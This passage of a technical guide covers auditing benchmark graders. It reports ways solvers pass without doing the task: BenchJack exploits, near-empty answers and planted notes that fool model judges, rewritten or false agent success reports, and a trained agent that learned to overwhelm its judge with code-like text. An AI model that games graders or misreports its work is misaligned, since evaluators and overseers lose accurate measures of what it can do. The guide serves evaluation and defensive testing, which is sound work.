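Wang and colleagues describe nine of these results as near-perfect. The exception is AgentBench, where the attack passed every task in one group and none in the others. The nine misses in SkillsBench came from containers that failed to load, so they aren't evidence of better grading.

Two of the attacks stretch the rules. The instructions to BenchJack forbid downloading files to cheat, yet the MLE-bench attack downloads the original competition data. On some WebArena tasks, a model judge grades the answer, and the script standing in for the solver also answered the requests meant for the judge. In a normal run, a solver could do this only if the benchmark sent both kinds of request to the same model. The attacks that change test results or write the score file have neither problem.

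These results show how a solver could cheat, but they are not evidence that any leaderboard entry did. BenchJack reads the grader's code and looks for an attack, whereas a solver in an ordinary evaluation has to come across one or already know about it. Evidence of cheating has to come from the solver's own records. For example, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's change history.

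BenchJack also reported 219 separate weaknesses. This count is less certain than the scores, because a model found the weaknesses by reading code and each attack confirms only the ones it uses. A benchmark with many weaknesses is also not necessarily easy to cheat. Most of the weaknesses affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. Logic gaps were common but usually needed a different attack for each task, while a single shared environment could be enough to pass every task.

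Houlamy and colleagues provide some independent support. They had coding agents devise attacks on tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer software projects. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks.

### Which errors to expect

BenchJack looks only for ways to pass without doing the task. An inspector also has to look for correct answers that the grader rejects. The kind of grader suggests which of these errors is more likely.

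When rule-based answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They rejected more correct answers when the solver was stronger, because stronger solvers also solve problems whose answers are long and can take many forms. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

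Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured false refusals by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Every refusal was therefore an error, and nobody had to judge the answers. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Much of this variation comes from the checkers' settings. Gupta and Joshi note that two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, and that spaces and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures.

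Xin also explains why the checker mentioned earlier accepts answers that are off by one once the reference answer reaches 10,000. The checker allows a fixed relative error, and an error of one in 10,000 is only 0.01%. An inspector could find this weakness by reading one line of code and asking what it permits for large numbers.

Test suites usually err by accepting wrong answers. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to make its test suite 80 times larger, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On larger software projects, Rajan had a model search for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed. Gupta and Joshi report that the model found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% when it had only one attempt. The result therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on the tests.

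Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, even when no one is trying to fool them. The judge mentioned earlier passed a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500. Rule-based graders can also err this way, as the logic-puzzle grader did when it rewarded lists of labels.

### Attacks on model judges

Any text a model judge reads can affect its verdict, even text unrelated to the task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges ten nearly empty responses, including a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. Gupta and Joshi report that, even though the judges could see the reference answer, GPT-o1 accepted 6.0% of these responses on average and GPT-4o 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B as many as 80.6%. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time.

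A solver that can search may do better than ten fixed responses. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for short sequences of tokens (the word pieces that language models process) that the judge itself would be likely to write in the answer's place. They chose these because a solver might also produce them during training. Replacing the answer with such sequences raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. Gupta and Joshi call this an upper bound. Adding tokens to the answer, a more realistic attack, worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on Llama-based judges and at most 23% of the time on Qwen- or Gemma-based judges.

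All these judges are now old, and recent large models resist at least the simplest planted instructions. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had judges choose between two responses, then added a note addressed to the judge at the end of the worse one. The note reversed 2.3% of correct verdicts by Claude Haiku 5.5 and by GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and 0.4% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, it reversed 77.3%. Subramanian did not adapt the prepared notes to each judge, so a solver that could keep trying might reverse more verdicts. Other attacks contain no instruction. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), emojis inserted into words can change how a judge reads them and make harmful content look harmless.

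It is unclear whether a different type of judge would help. Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easy to fool with patterns such as empty or garbled text, while those that output only a verdict were much harder to fool. But Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, and the planted note reversed from 0% to 49% of their correct verdicts. The attacks differed, so the findings don't directly conflict, but skipping the written reasoning is not enough to protect a judge.

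Judges of agents can also be misled by an agent's description of its own work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests this effect in 800 recorded attempts at web tasks by rewriting the agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case, the agent selected 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge changed its verdict from failure to success after the rewritten reasoning claimed that the system had confirmed the correct date. Such invented progress raised false acceptances by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and another judge, while a more confident style without new claims typically added 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18.

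Agents can mislead judges without anyone rewriting their reasoning. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish real successes from an agent's false reports of success. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of conversations with users, no combination of five judge models and several prompts scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Giving the judge the full task specification did not solve the problem. An inspector should therefore treat the agent's account of its work as untrusted input, and check whether the judge also receives evidence that the agent could not have written.

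*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade free-text answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The solvers were told to pad their answers, offer several possibilities when unsure, or give the correct answer first and contradict it later. These tactics generally did not raise scores and often lowered them. Yes-or-no grading was also safer than partial credit. On a set of difficult science questions, offering several possibilities under yes-or-no grading turned a rejection into an acceptance in at most 9.4% of cases for any combination of solver and judge. With partial credit, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases.

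The reference answer alone can't explain this result, since the judges that accepted a colon also had a reference answer. The choice of judge probably explains part of the difference. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, and on one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets it accepted only 9.0% of the nearly empty responses, compared with 51.4% for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The attacks also differed, since a hedged answer, unlike a colon, contains claims that the judge can compare with the reference. Khatore and colleagues used fixed prompts and did not look for the best attack on each judge. One of their four judges, Gemma-2-2B, gave far higher scores than the others on the science questions, sometimes accepting every answer in a group.

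A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of how it will respond to an attack. In *Gaming the Judge*, judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how easily false reasoning swayed them. Huang and colleagues improved a small judge's ability to recognise correct answers through training, but when they used the trained judge to reward a solver, the solver learned to exploit it. The untrained judge was less accurate but showed no sign of being exploited in the same kind of training.

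## Building near-miss and forged answers with known labels

Reading a grader's code suggests where it might fail, but a tester needs answers known to be right or wrong to confirm and measure a failure. A useful test set contains the reference solution, correct answers in another form, an empty answer, near-misses and forgeries. Without the correct answers, a grader that rejects every answer would look perfect.

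### Cancelling and refunding a booking

Suppose an agent must cancel a customer's booking and refund the full $120 price. The grader can read the agent's messages and the database from before and after the run, but it checks only whether the booking's status is now "cancelled". A tester writes seven test answers, or candidates, for this grader.

| Candidate | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution: cancels and refunds $120 | Correct | Pass |
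| Correct in another form: also looks up the booking a second time | Correct | Pass |
| Empty: does nothing | Wrong | Refuse |
| Forgery: does nothing, but reports a cancellation and refund | Wrong | Refuse |
| Near-miss: cancels without a refund | Wrong | Pass |
| Near-miss: cancels and refunds $119 | Wrong | Pass |
| Near-miss: cancels and refunds $120 twice | Wrong | Pass |

The grader passes three of the five wrong candidates and both correct ones, so its false-acceptance rate is 3/5 and its false-refusal rate is 0/2. Its verdict is right for four of the seven candidates (57%), whereas a grader that refused everything would be right for five.

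Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of candidates whose verdict matches the label, and p_e is the share that would match by chance if the grader gave out the same number of passes at random. The grader passes 5/7 of the candidates and 2/7 are correct, so

p_e = (5/7 × 2/7) + (2/7 × 5/7) = 20/49 ≈ 0.41

κ = (28/49 − 20/49) / (29/49) = 8/29 ≈ 0.28

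Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The grader that refuses everything gets exactly 0.

Now suppose the tester adds a check that the database contains a refund of $120. The grader then rejects the candidates with no refund and with a $119 refund, and kappa rises to 0.70. But the double refund still passes, because the database contains a refund of $120. The grader has to count the refunds to catch it.

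Kappa and the error rates both depend on which candidates the tester chose. Adding five empty runs would cut the original grader's false-acceptance rate from 3/5 to 3/10 and raise its kappa to 0.44, though the grader would be no better. In Xin's audit, one checker passed off-by-one answers only when the reference was 10,000 or more. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, 16.0%, reflects only the mix of problems. Reporting results separately for each kind of candidate is therefore more informative.

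The labels can also depend on rules that the task description doesn't mention. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refund may require the agent to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards. Under such a policy, an agent that refunds the right amount without asking has failed, even though the database shows the correct refund.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to make a realistic forgery from a genuine run. In a banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity and record this in the database. They deleted the recording step but kept the conversation, which included the customer's date of birth. One automatically written grader passed the altered run because it accepted the conversation as proof of verification.

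### Altering the reference solution

Writing every candidate by hand is slow. Most small changes to a correct answer make it wrong, so a program can produce many near-misses from one reference solution. But each kind of change sometimes leaves the answer correct.

| Change | Example | When the answer may still be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one step | Leave a form field empty | The field already had the right default value |
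| Move one value to its neighbour | Refund $119 instead of $120 | The task allows a tolerance |
| Cut the solution short | Run only the first three quarters of a script | The rest only prints messages |
| Corrupt one output file | Multiply the first number by 1.1 | The task leaves that number open |
| Add a side effect | Send the last request twice | The application ignores the repeat |

Zhang and colleagues show how much these exceptions matter. They altered the reference solutions of 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 by cutting the script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered candidates, which would be a false-acceptance rate of 33% if all 133 were wrong. But 34 of the 44 met every requirement of the task, which leaves 10 false acceptances among 99 wrong candidates, or about 10%. On TB-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, the same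 correction reduces the rate from 32% to about 5%.

One harmless change, in a program that locates damage in a metal plate, replaced "less than or equal to zero" with "less than zero" in one comparison. The change looks like a typical bug, but the program still found the damage.

For this correction, Zhang and colleagues looked for mistaken labels only among the altered candidates that passed the tests. If the tests rejected an altered answer that was still correct, it counted as a correct rejection. To find false rejections, a tester needs changes that cannot affect correctness, such as the extra lookup in the booking example or the rewritten formulas in Xin's audit.

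Programming courses use the same technique. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, a system that builds a grader for a homework problem from its reference solution. Questioner makes small edits to the solution, such as replacing "<" with "<=" or "and" with "or", and uses the resulting programs to determine how many rounds of testing the grader needs. For one problem, the grader needed 21 rounds to expose nine wrong programs. Teachers can add their own wrong programs, and they occasionally have to switch off an edit.

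Programming contest problems can also include deliberately wrong programs. The package format described in Kattis' *Directory structure* has separate folders for submissions that should give a wrong answer and submissions that should exceed the time limit. If a program from the second folder finishes in time, the problem's author knows that the tests are too easy. But wrong submissions are optional. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) requires only a configuration file, the problem statement, a secret test case, a program that checks the test inputs and one accepted solution. A problem can therefore meet the specification even if nobody has checked that its tests reject wrong programs.

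### Five gates for a trustworthy label

Zhang and colleagues were building a system that writes graders and wanted to compare its verdicts with those of official benchmark graders, so they needed reliable labels. They trusted an official verdict only if the task passed a series of checks, which they call gates.

| Gate | Requirement | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The official grader accepts the reference solution | A broken test environment |
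| G2 | The grader accepts some candidates and refuses others | A grader that always gives the same verdict |
| G3 | Deleting a check from the grader changes the verdict on some candidate | A check that no candidate exercises |
| G4 | A person resolves every contradiction between label and verdict | A mislabelled candidate or a faulty grader |
| G5 | Three runs give the same verdicts | Unstable grading |

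Gate G1 alone removed half of the Terminal-Bench tasks. Of 66 reference solutions, 22 failed their own tests, 10 produced no verdict and one had an environment that did not build. Zhang and colleagues attributed these failures to their own setup and did not count them against the graders. Without this gate, they might have mistaken a rejection caused by a missing software package for good grading.

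G4 matters most for finding weaknesses. When a supposedly wrong candidate passes, a person decides whether the candidate is actually correct or the grader is wrong, and may not drop the case. If the candidate is correct, it gets a new label. If the grader is wrong, Zhang and colleagues record a defect and stop using that verdict as a label. The remaining verdicts are more reliable, but they no longer represent the whole benchmark because the worst ones have been removed.

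Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on SWE-bench Verified and on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, but only G1, G2 and G4 on the two terminal benchmarks. These runs and a separate audit of three other benchmarks revealed defects in six official sets of graders. The researchers confirmed each defect by running a candidate through the real grader.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
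|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks refuse an empty run but accept a near-miss; on 24 more, an empty run passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong candidate or refuse a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 tasks change their verdict on identical input; 47 refuse a correct paraphrase |
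| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective output |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective output |

The Terminal-Bench row understates the share of defective graders because only 33 of the 66 tasks were usable. Six of those 33 tasks (18%) had defective graders.

On the 33 weaker τ²-bench tasks, the graders rejected only 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped a step or got one value slightly wrong had almost an even chance of passing. The reference solutions for the other 24 tasks leave the database unchanged. On 23 of these tasks, the grader checks only the database, so an empty run gets full marks. An empty answer is the easiest candidate to write, and it exposed the most serious fault here.

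Zhang and colleagues tested 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks with an empty patch and, where possible, the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. The tests rejected these every time on 138 tasks, and the other two tasks were unstable. But Rajan had already searched for wrong patches that pass and found them on many tasks from the same benchmark. A grader that rejects simple near-misses can therefore still accept wrong answers that take a search to find.

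To audit Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks, Zhang and colleagues had a language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code. For each boundary between passing and failing, the model wrote one candidate answer just outside it and one just inside. These candidates test a grader harder than blind changes to the reference solution, because they target what the grader checks. The model also reported 723 suspected defects, and a second model, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 of the suspected defects, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks.

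Many of these graders checked something close to the right result but not the result itself. One compared five totals in a data-processing task but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Another searched the text of a statistical script for five patterns and passed a solution whose results were random numbers. Others were too strict, including one that gave no credit for standard syntax. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived review, 91 would make a grader too lenient and 29 too strict.

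MCP-Atlas uses one model judge for all its tasks, which allowed a precise test of the judge's tolerance. The judge's instructions are to accept numbers within 5% of the reference. It rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 of the 500 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. Answers on either side of a stated limit have clear labels, so the tester doesn't have to decide what counts as close enough.

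### Fuzzing a grader

Fuzzing means running a program on many systematically varied inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. Ray applied this to graders for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls (structured messages in which a model names a program to run and the values to give it). For each kind of task, Ray wrote a faulty grader and a stricter one, and gave both the same candidate answers.

The arithmetic candidates included answers that contradicted themselves, gave the result without marking it as final, or were only roughly right. Others were correct but written in an unusual form, such as a fraction or words. The tool calls had missing or extra fields, the wrong tool name, wrong values, or the same field twice. The wrong programs included some that returned memorised answers to the visible tests, ran forever, or used the wrong function name. Averaged over ten runs, the faulty graders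 accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the stricter graders accepted none.

Ray then added the missing checks to the faulty graders one at a time.

| Grader | Check added | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None: accepts the first number it finds | 100 of 120 |
| | Require a marked final answer | 28 of 120 |
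| | Refuse contradictory answers | 28 of 120 |
| | Compare numbers more exactly | 0 of 120 |
| Tool calls | None: checks only for required fields | 437 of 500 |
| | Check the tool name | 374 of 500 |
| | Check the values | 187 of 500 |
| | Refuse extra fields | 124 of 500 |
| | Refuse duplicate fields | 62 of 500 |
| | Require a single object and no other text | 0 of 500 |

This shows which fix removes which errors, but the order of the checks affects the result. Refusing contradictory answers seems useless for arithmetic, probably because requiring a marked final answer had already eliminated them. If the contradiction check had come first, it might have eliminated them instead.

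Ray's main test sets for tool calls and programs contained no correct candidates, so a grader that rejected everything would have produced the same zeros. A smaller test on programs included four correct candidates, and the stricter grader accepted all four.

A grader can even reject every wrong answer without checking the content of any of them. Ray ran 80 of the wrong tool calls through jsonschema, a widely used library that checks whether data has the required structure, and it accepted none. But all 80 had ended in a parsing error, so the library never checked a name or a value. The result doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed call with the wrong value. A tester therefore has to record whether the grader could read each candidate, and include wrong answers in exactly the format it expects.

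Crashes can also hide what is wrong with a grader. Xin counted them separately and found that one answer checker gave a verdict on only 87.3% of correct answers but accepted all of those, so it needs a better parser rather than a looser comparison. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one when they calculate kappa. Graders written by a coding agent called pi had a kappa of 0.67 on the Terminal-Bench candidates they judged, the highest of any system. But they gave no verdict on 67 of 189 candidates, and counting these as errors reduced their kappa to 0.05.

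Some disagreements between graders are not errors. When Ray replayed arithmetic answers through math-verify, a popular answer checker, the false-acceptance rate was 10 in 60. All ten answers gave the right number in a sentence but lacked the marker that Ray required for a final answer. They are wrong only if the task asked for the marker. Xin lists in advance the formats each checker is claimed to handle, and does not count it as an error when a checker refuses a format outside that list.

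### Unrequested side effects

Most of the near-misses so far leave something out or get it wrong. A solver can also do everything the task requires and then do something extra, like the agent that refunds the customer twice. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two benchmarks detect such extra actions.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as payment and music services. In one task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who still owe their share of a dinner, and the reference solution sends three. Abrich sent the last request twice, and the run still passed. The tests match each new request to the person who owes the money but do not count the requests.

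Abrich repeated the final change in the reference solutions of 48 tasks, and 39 of these runs passed. A separate check of the database, made before the grader ran, showed that the repeat had added no recorded change in 33 of the 39, so those passes should not be counted as false acceptances. The other six did create something extra, and they came from two task templates with three variants each.

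WorkArena tests agents on web forms in business software. Its grader is meant to detect changes to fields that the task doesn't mention. A script on the page sets a warning flag when such a field changes, and the grader reads the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which normally erases the flag. When the grader ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

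Running the grader after every step helped only partly. It caught the extra field whenever the agent filled it in first. When the agent filled it in last, the grader caught all four drop-down menus but missed all eight text and reference fields. This is probably because a browser reports a change to a text field only when the user moves on to something else. If the next action is to submit the form, the browser reports the change just before the page disappears. Altering a saved database record would not reveal this fault, because it depends on the order of the agent's actions.

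Neither benchmark's graders made a confirmed mistake on runs with missing or incorrect work. AppWorld's rejected all 168 of these runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the omitted field already had the right value by default, so the result was correct. Abrich also gave graders 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another recipient, and they rejected every one. But Abrich designed the changes after reading the graders' code, so the contrast may partly reflect where Abrich chose to look. The near-misses that passed on τ²-bench show that other graders do miss omitted steps.

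Some evidence suggests that agents make these mistakes on their own. In AppWorld's published results, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request also sent a duplicate. All 29 failed, so the loophole had not inflated any of those scores. In training, however, a duplicate that passes earns the same reward as a correct run, so the reward does not discourage the agent from sending it.

Some side effects leave no trace in the final state. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on digital ownership tokens, includes runs that give someone else permission to move a token and then immediately revoke that permission. A grader that only compares the final state with the expected one cannot detect this, so it also needs the record of transactions. Of the benchmark's 1,357 altered runs, only 552 contain faults that an agent could produce with the benchmark's tools. Others, such as a transaction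 signed by the wrong account, test the grader directly because the tools would block them. It makes sense to report these separately, since missing one is a flaw in the grader that a solver cannot exploit through those tools.

### Invalid constructions and slow programs

Some tasks have no single reference solution to compare answers with. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 126 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties. Many different objects may qualify, so the grader has to check the properties themselves. If it omits one, it will accept objects that don't solve the problem. Abrich cites an anonymous 2026 conference submission, *Accepted but invalid*, which found that MathConstruct's published graders accepted all 127 invalid constructions they could be tested with. These were crafted to expose faults, so the graders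 may still reject other wrong constructions.

*The Endless Exam* (2026), a more recent benchmark of the same kind, tests for this with invalid candidates that include objects with duplicate elements, the wrong dimensions, forbidden patterns or a false claim about their size. For problems that limit the angle between points on a sphere, the candidates lie exactly on the limit, where rounding errors are most likely to change the verdict. Theّ paper also compares the grader's decisions on some small cases with an exhaustive check of the definition, and adds a second grader with separate code for the mathematics. The graders rejected every deliberately invalid candidate and accepted all 69 reference constructions. However, they share the code that reads the answer, so a fault there could cause errors in both.

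When speed is part of the task, a program can give the right output on every test and still be wrong because it would take hours on a large input. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *HARDTESTGEN* that 46% of the programs that passed the tests in CodeContests, a public collection of contest problems, gave correct results but were too slow for the original contests' tests. In APPS, another such collection, 60% of passing programs were wrong.

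*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the work, gives a simple example. Given a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights, one may start on any square and keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A naive program tries every starting square and counts the moves from each. On random heights, walks end almost immediately, and the program makes about 170,000 comparisons. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program makes about 5 billion. Random tests will practically never contain such a row, however many are generated.

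To find such inputs, He et al. ask a language model to describe several flawed solutions, work out which inputs would make each one fail or run too slowly, and write a program that generates those inputs. They measure how well the resulting tests work against labels from the original contests, which they get by running the official tests or submitting programs to the contest website.

The benefit of adding worst-case inputs depends on which model writes the programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, adding them raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 64.7% to 79.2%. For the stronger GPT-4o, it rose only from 91.2% to 93.2%. In both cases, the tests rejected hardly any more correct programs than before. He et al. think that weaker programmers more often write solutions that are correct but slow.

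People can also supply hard inputs. On Codeforces, a contest website, participants can "hack" a solution by finding an input that breaks it. *Codehacks* (2025) collects successful hacks for testing programs written by language models. Codeforces had already run many tests on the hacked solutions, so these inputs tend to be unusual cases that would be hard to think of from scratch.

### Comparing constructed answers with real attempts

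All of these candidates depend on someone imagining how an answer could go wrong. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *GAIA2* by testing their grader in two ways. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, and the grader compares each change an agent makes with a list of reference actions. Froger and colleagues first altered the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the run correct or make it wrong. These tests were quick to repeat after every change to the grader, but they could catch only errors the developers had anticipated, and the altered runs did not necessarily resemble anything an agent would do.

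Froger and colleagues therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The grader agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A simpler grader, which gave the whole run and the criteria to a language model, agreed with 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Real runs take a lot of work to label, but they show how the grader performs on the mistakes that agents actually make.

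Runs from ordinary use don't cover what a solver may learn to do when the grader provides its reward. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of their grader, the agent learned to cheat on search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. It filled that message with increasingly complex text that looked like program code and contained no answer. The text overwhelmed the language model that compared the message with the reference, and the grader passed it.

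## Checking that every refusal can fire

Testing a grader on a set of wrong answers shows which ones it rejects, but not which of its checks rejected them. For example, after the tester's final repair, the booking grader checks that the booking's status is "cancelled", that the database contains a refund of $120, and that there is exactly one refund. It judges all seven candidates correctly, so its kappa is 1. The table shows which checks each of the five wrong candidates passes and fails.

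| Wrong candidate | Status is "cancelled" | A $120 refund exists | Exactly one refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Forgery: only reports success | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Near-miss: no refund | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Near-miss: refunds $119 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Near-miss: refunds $120 twice | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If a programmer deleted the status check by mistake, no verdict would change, because both candidates that fail it also fail the refund checks. An agent could then refund the money, leave the booking in place and pass. The tester needs one more candidate, which refunds $120 without cancelling.

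### Deleting one check at a time

Mutation testing finds such gaps systematically. Programmers have used it since the 1970s to judge how good a program's tests are. They make a small change to the program, run the tests and see whether any fail. Here the program is the grader, and the candidates are its tests. The tester deletes or weakens one check, grades every candidate again, notes whether any verdict changed, and restores the check before testing the next.

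score = changes exposed / (changes made − changes that can make no difference)

The booking grader scores 2/3. The $119 refund exposes deletion of the amount check and the double refund exposes deletion of the counting check, but nothing exposes deletion of the status check.

When a grader requires every check to pass, a wrong candidate can reveal that a check was deleted only if it fails that check and no other. Each wrong candidate can therefore reveal at most one deletion, so a grader with 100 checks needs at least 100 wrong candidates for a perfect score. The empty run and the forgery fail all three checks, so they reveal no deletions. Near-misses with a single fault are the most useful candidates here.

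When one check hides another, *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the interfering check from both versions of the grader, then compares them. With both refund checks gone, the empty run would show whether the status check works. The paper counts these results separately because they show only what the check does when the others are absent. It also requires a real verdict from both versions, so a crash does not count as exposing a change.

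Yin and colleagues applied 1,410 changes to the graders of 222 tasks, and their test answers exposed every one. But they wrote the list of changes by hand, two to eleven per task, and included a task only if its test answers exposed all of them. The perfect result therefore applies to their selected test set, not to benchmarks in general.

Zhang and colleagues' gate G3 uses the same idea, and all 140 of their SWE-bench Verified tasks passed it. As worded, the gate requires only one exposed deletion per task, so passing it does not show that every test can fire.

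### Changes that make no difference

Some deletions survive because no answer could expose them. If a grader checks the booking's status twice, deleting either check changes nothing. Counting such deletions as failures makes the candidates look worse than they are, but assuming that every surviving deletion is harmless would remove all the failures from the formula and give any set of candidates a perfect score.

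*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) shows how misleading that assumption could be. The study made small changes to programs with formal proofs of correctness, including three checkers, and the proofs failed to catch 96 of the changes. An AI agent sorted those 96 by cause. It judged that only 10 made no difference and that another 32 made a program reject more than it should, which the program's specification allowed.

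Each exclusion therefore needs its own reason. An exclusion may also reveal code that the grader doesn't need, since a check that no input can reach can't reject any answer.

### Passing without examining anything

A vacuous pass occurs when a grader reports success without examining what it was supposed to check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example from its own catalogue of 69 agent tasks. The agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the grader checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty file satisfies both conditions, because both totals are zero and there are no transactions to categorise. An agent could therefore pass by deleting all the rows, which the instructions forbade but the grader did not check.

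Reviewers easily miss this kind of fault because each check is correct as written. To prevent it, a grader should first check that the material exists. The repaired grader requires every transaction on a list of the originals to be present, so it also catches an agent that deletes only the awkward ones.

Sometimes the grader itself discards the material it should check. Another task in the catalogue was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its grader searched the document for citations to law report series on a reference list, then looked up each one it found. An invented citation to a series not on the list was never looked up, so the document passed.

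Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faults in the catalogue's graders, all of which had passed review. They classify all 47 faults as vacuous, but their own breakdown doesn't support that, because two of the graders rejected correct work and 11 reported a bad answer as a failure of the grader to run.

A grader can also pass an answer because its checks never ran. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, an automatic grader that decides whether a new version of software can be released. One of its databases was not ready, so only six of its eight consistency checks ran, and neither of its two false-alarm checks did. For about two weeks, the gate looked for violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and passed. After Jeon added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and made the gate compare the number of checks that ran with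 the number expected, the next run failed.

Public benchmarks have had the same fault. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. They also dropped three SWE-bench tasks whose graders misread test output and gave full credit when they counted no tests.

Hardware engineers ran into this problem much earlier, when they began proving properties of chip designs automatically. In 2001, Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of the properties in a first round of verification were trivially true, and that this always pointed to a real problem.

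### Hill's study of one grader

In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) measured how many of a grader's refusals anyone had tested. Hill wrote the grader, VAC, to check packages of evaluation results before they enter a public registry. A package contains data files, a digital fingerprint of each file and some headline numbers. VAC checks the fingerprints and recomputes the numbers from the data.

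The study began after an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, forged a package with a stated count of 9,999 verdicts when the real data contained three. D'Erme replaced the data file with the single word "null" and updated its fingerprint to match. VAC had nothing to recompute, so it found no mismatch and accepted the package.

Hill merged D'Erme's fix and then found four more forgeries by hand:

- Headline numbers written as text escaped the comparison with the data.
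- A package could leave out the check that recomputed one of its numbers.
- Capitalising severity labels such as "critical" gave failed security tests a weight of zero, which lowered a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.
- Stamps identifying the test setup led to a refusal if they were wrong, but not if they were missing.

To find out how widespread the problem was, Hill listed the 112 statements in VAC that record a reason for refusal and deleted them one at a time. After each deletion, Hill ran VAC's test suite, which contains one honest package that VAC must accept and 16 tampered packages that it must refuse. The suite did not detect 75 of the 112 deletions.

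| Stage | Deletions exposed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fixing the four faults | 37 of 112 | 33.0% |
| After fixing them | 39 of 119 | 32.8% |
| After writing a test for each of the 75 surviving refusals | 112 of 119 | 94.1% |
| Later version of VAC | 143 of 143 | 100% |

Hill had made the tampered packages to prove that VAC could refuse. On their own, they exposed only 10 of the 112 deletions, and they could not have exposed more than 16 because each package can expose at most one.

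Fixing the four faults hardly changed the score. The fixes added seven refusals, and the tests covered only two of them. Among the original 112 refusals, the number exposed stayed at 37. The fixes were worth making because they stopped four working forgeries, but they gave no information about the refusals that nobody had yet attacked.

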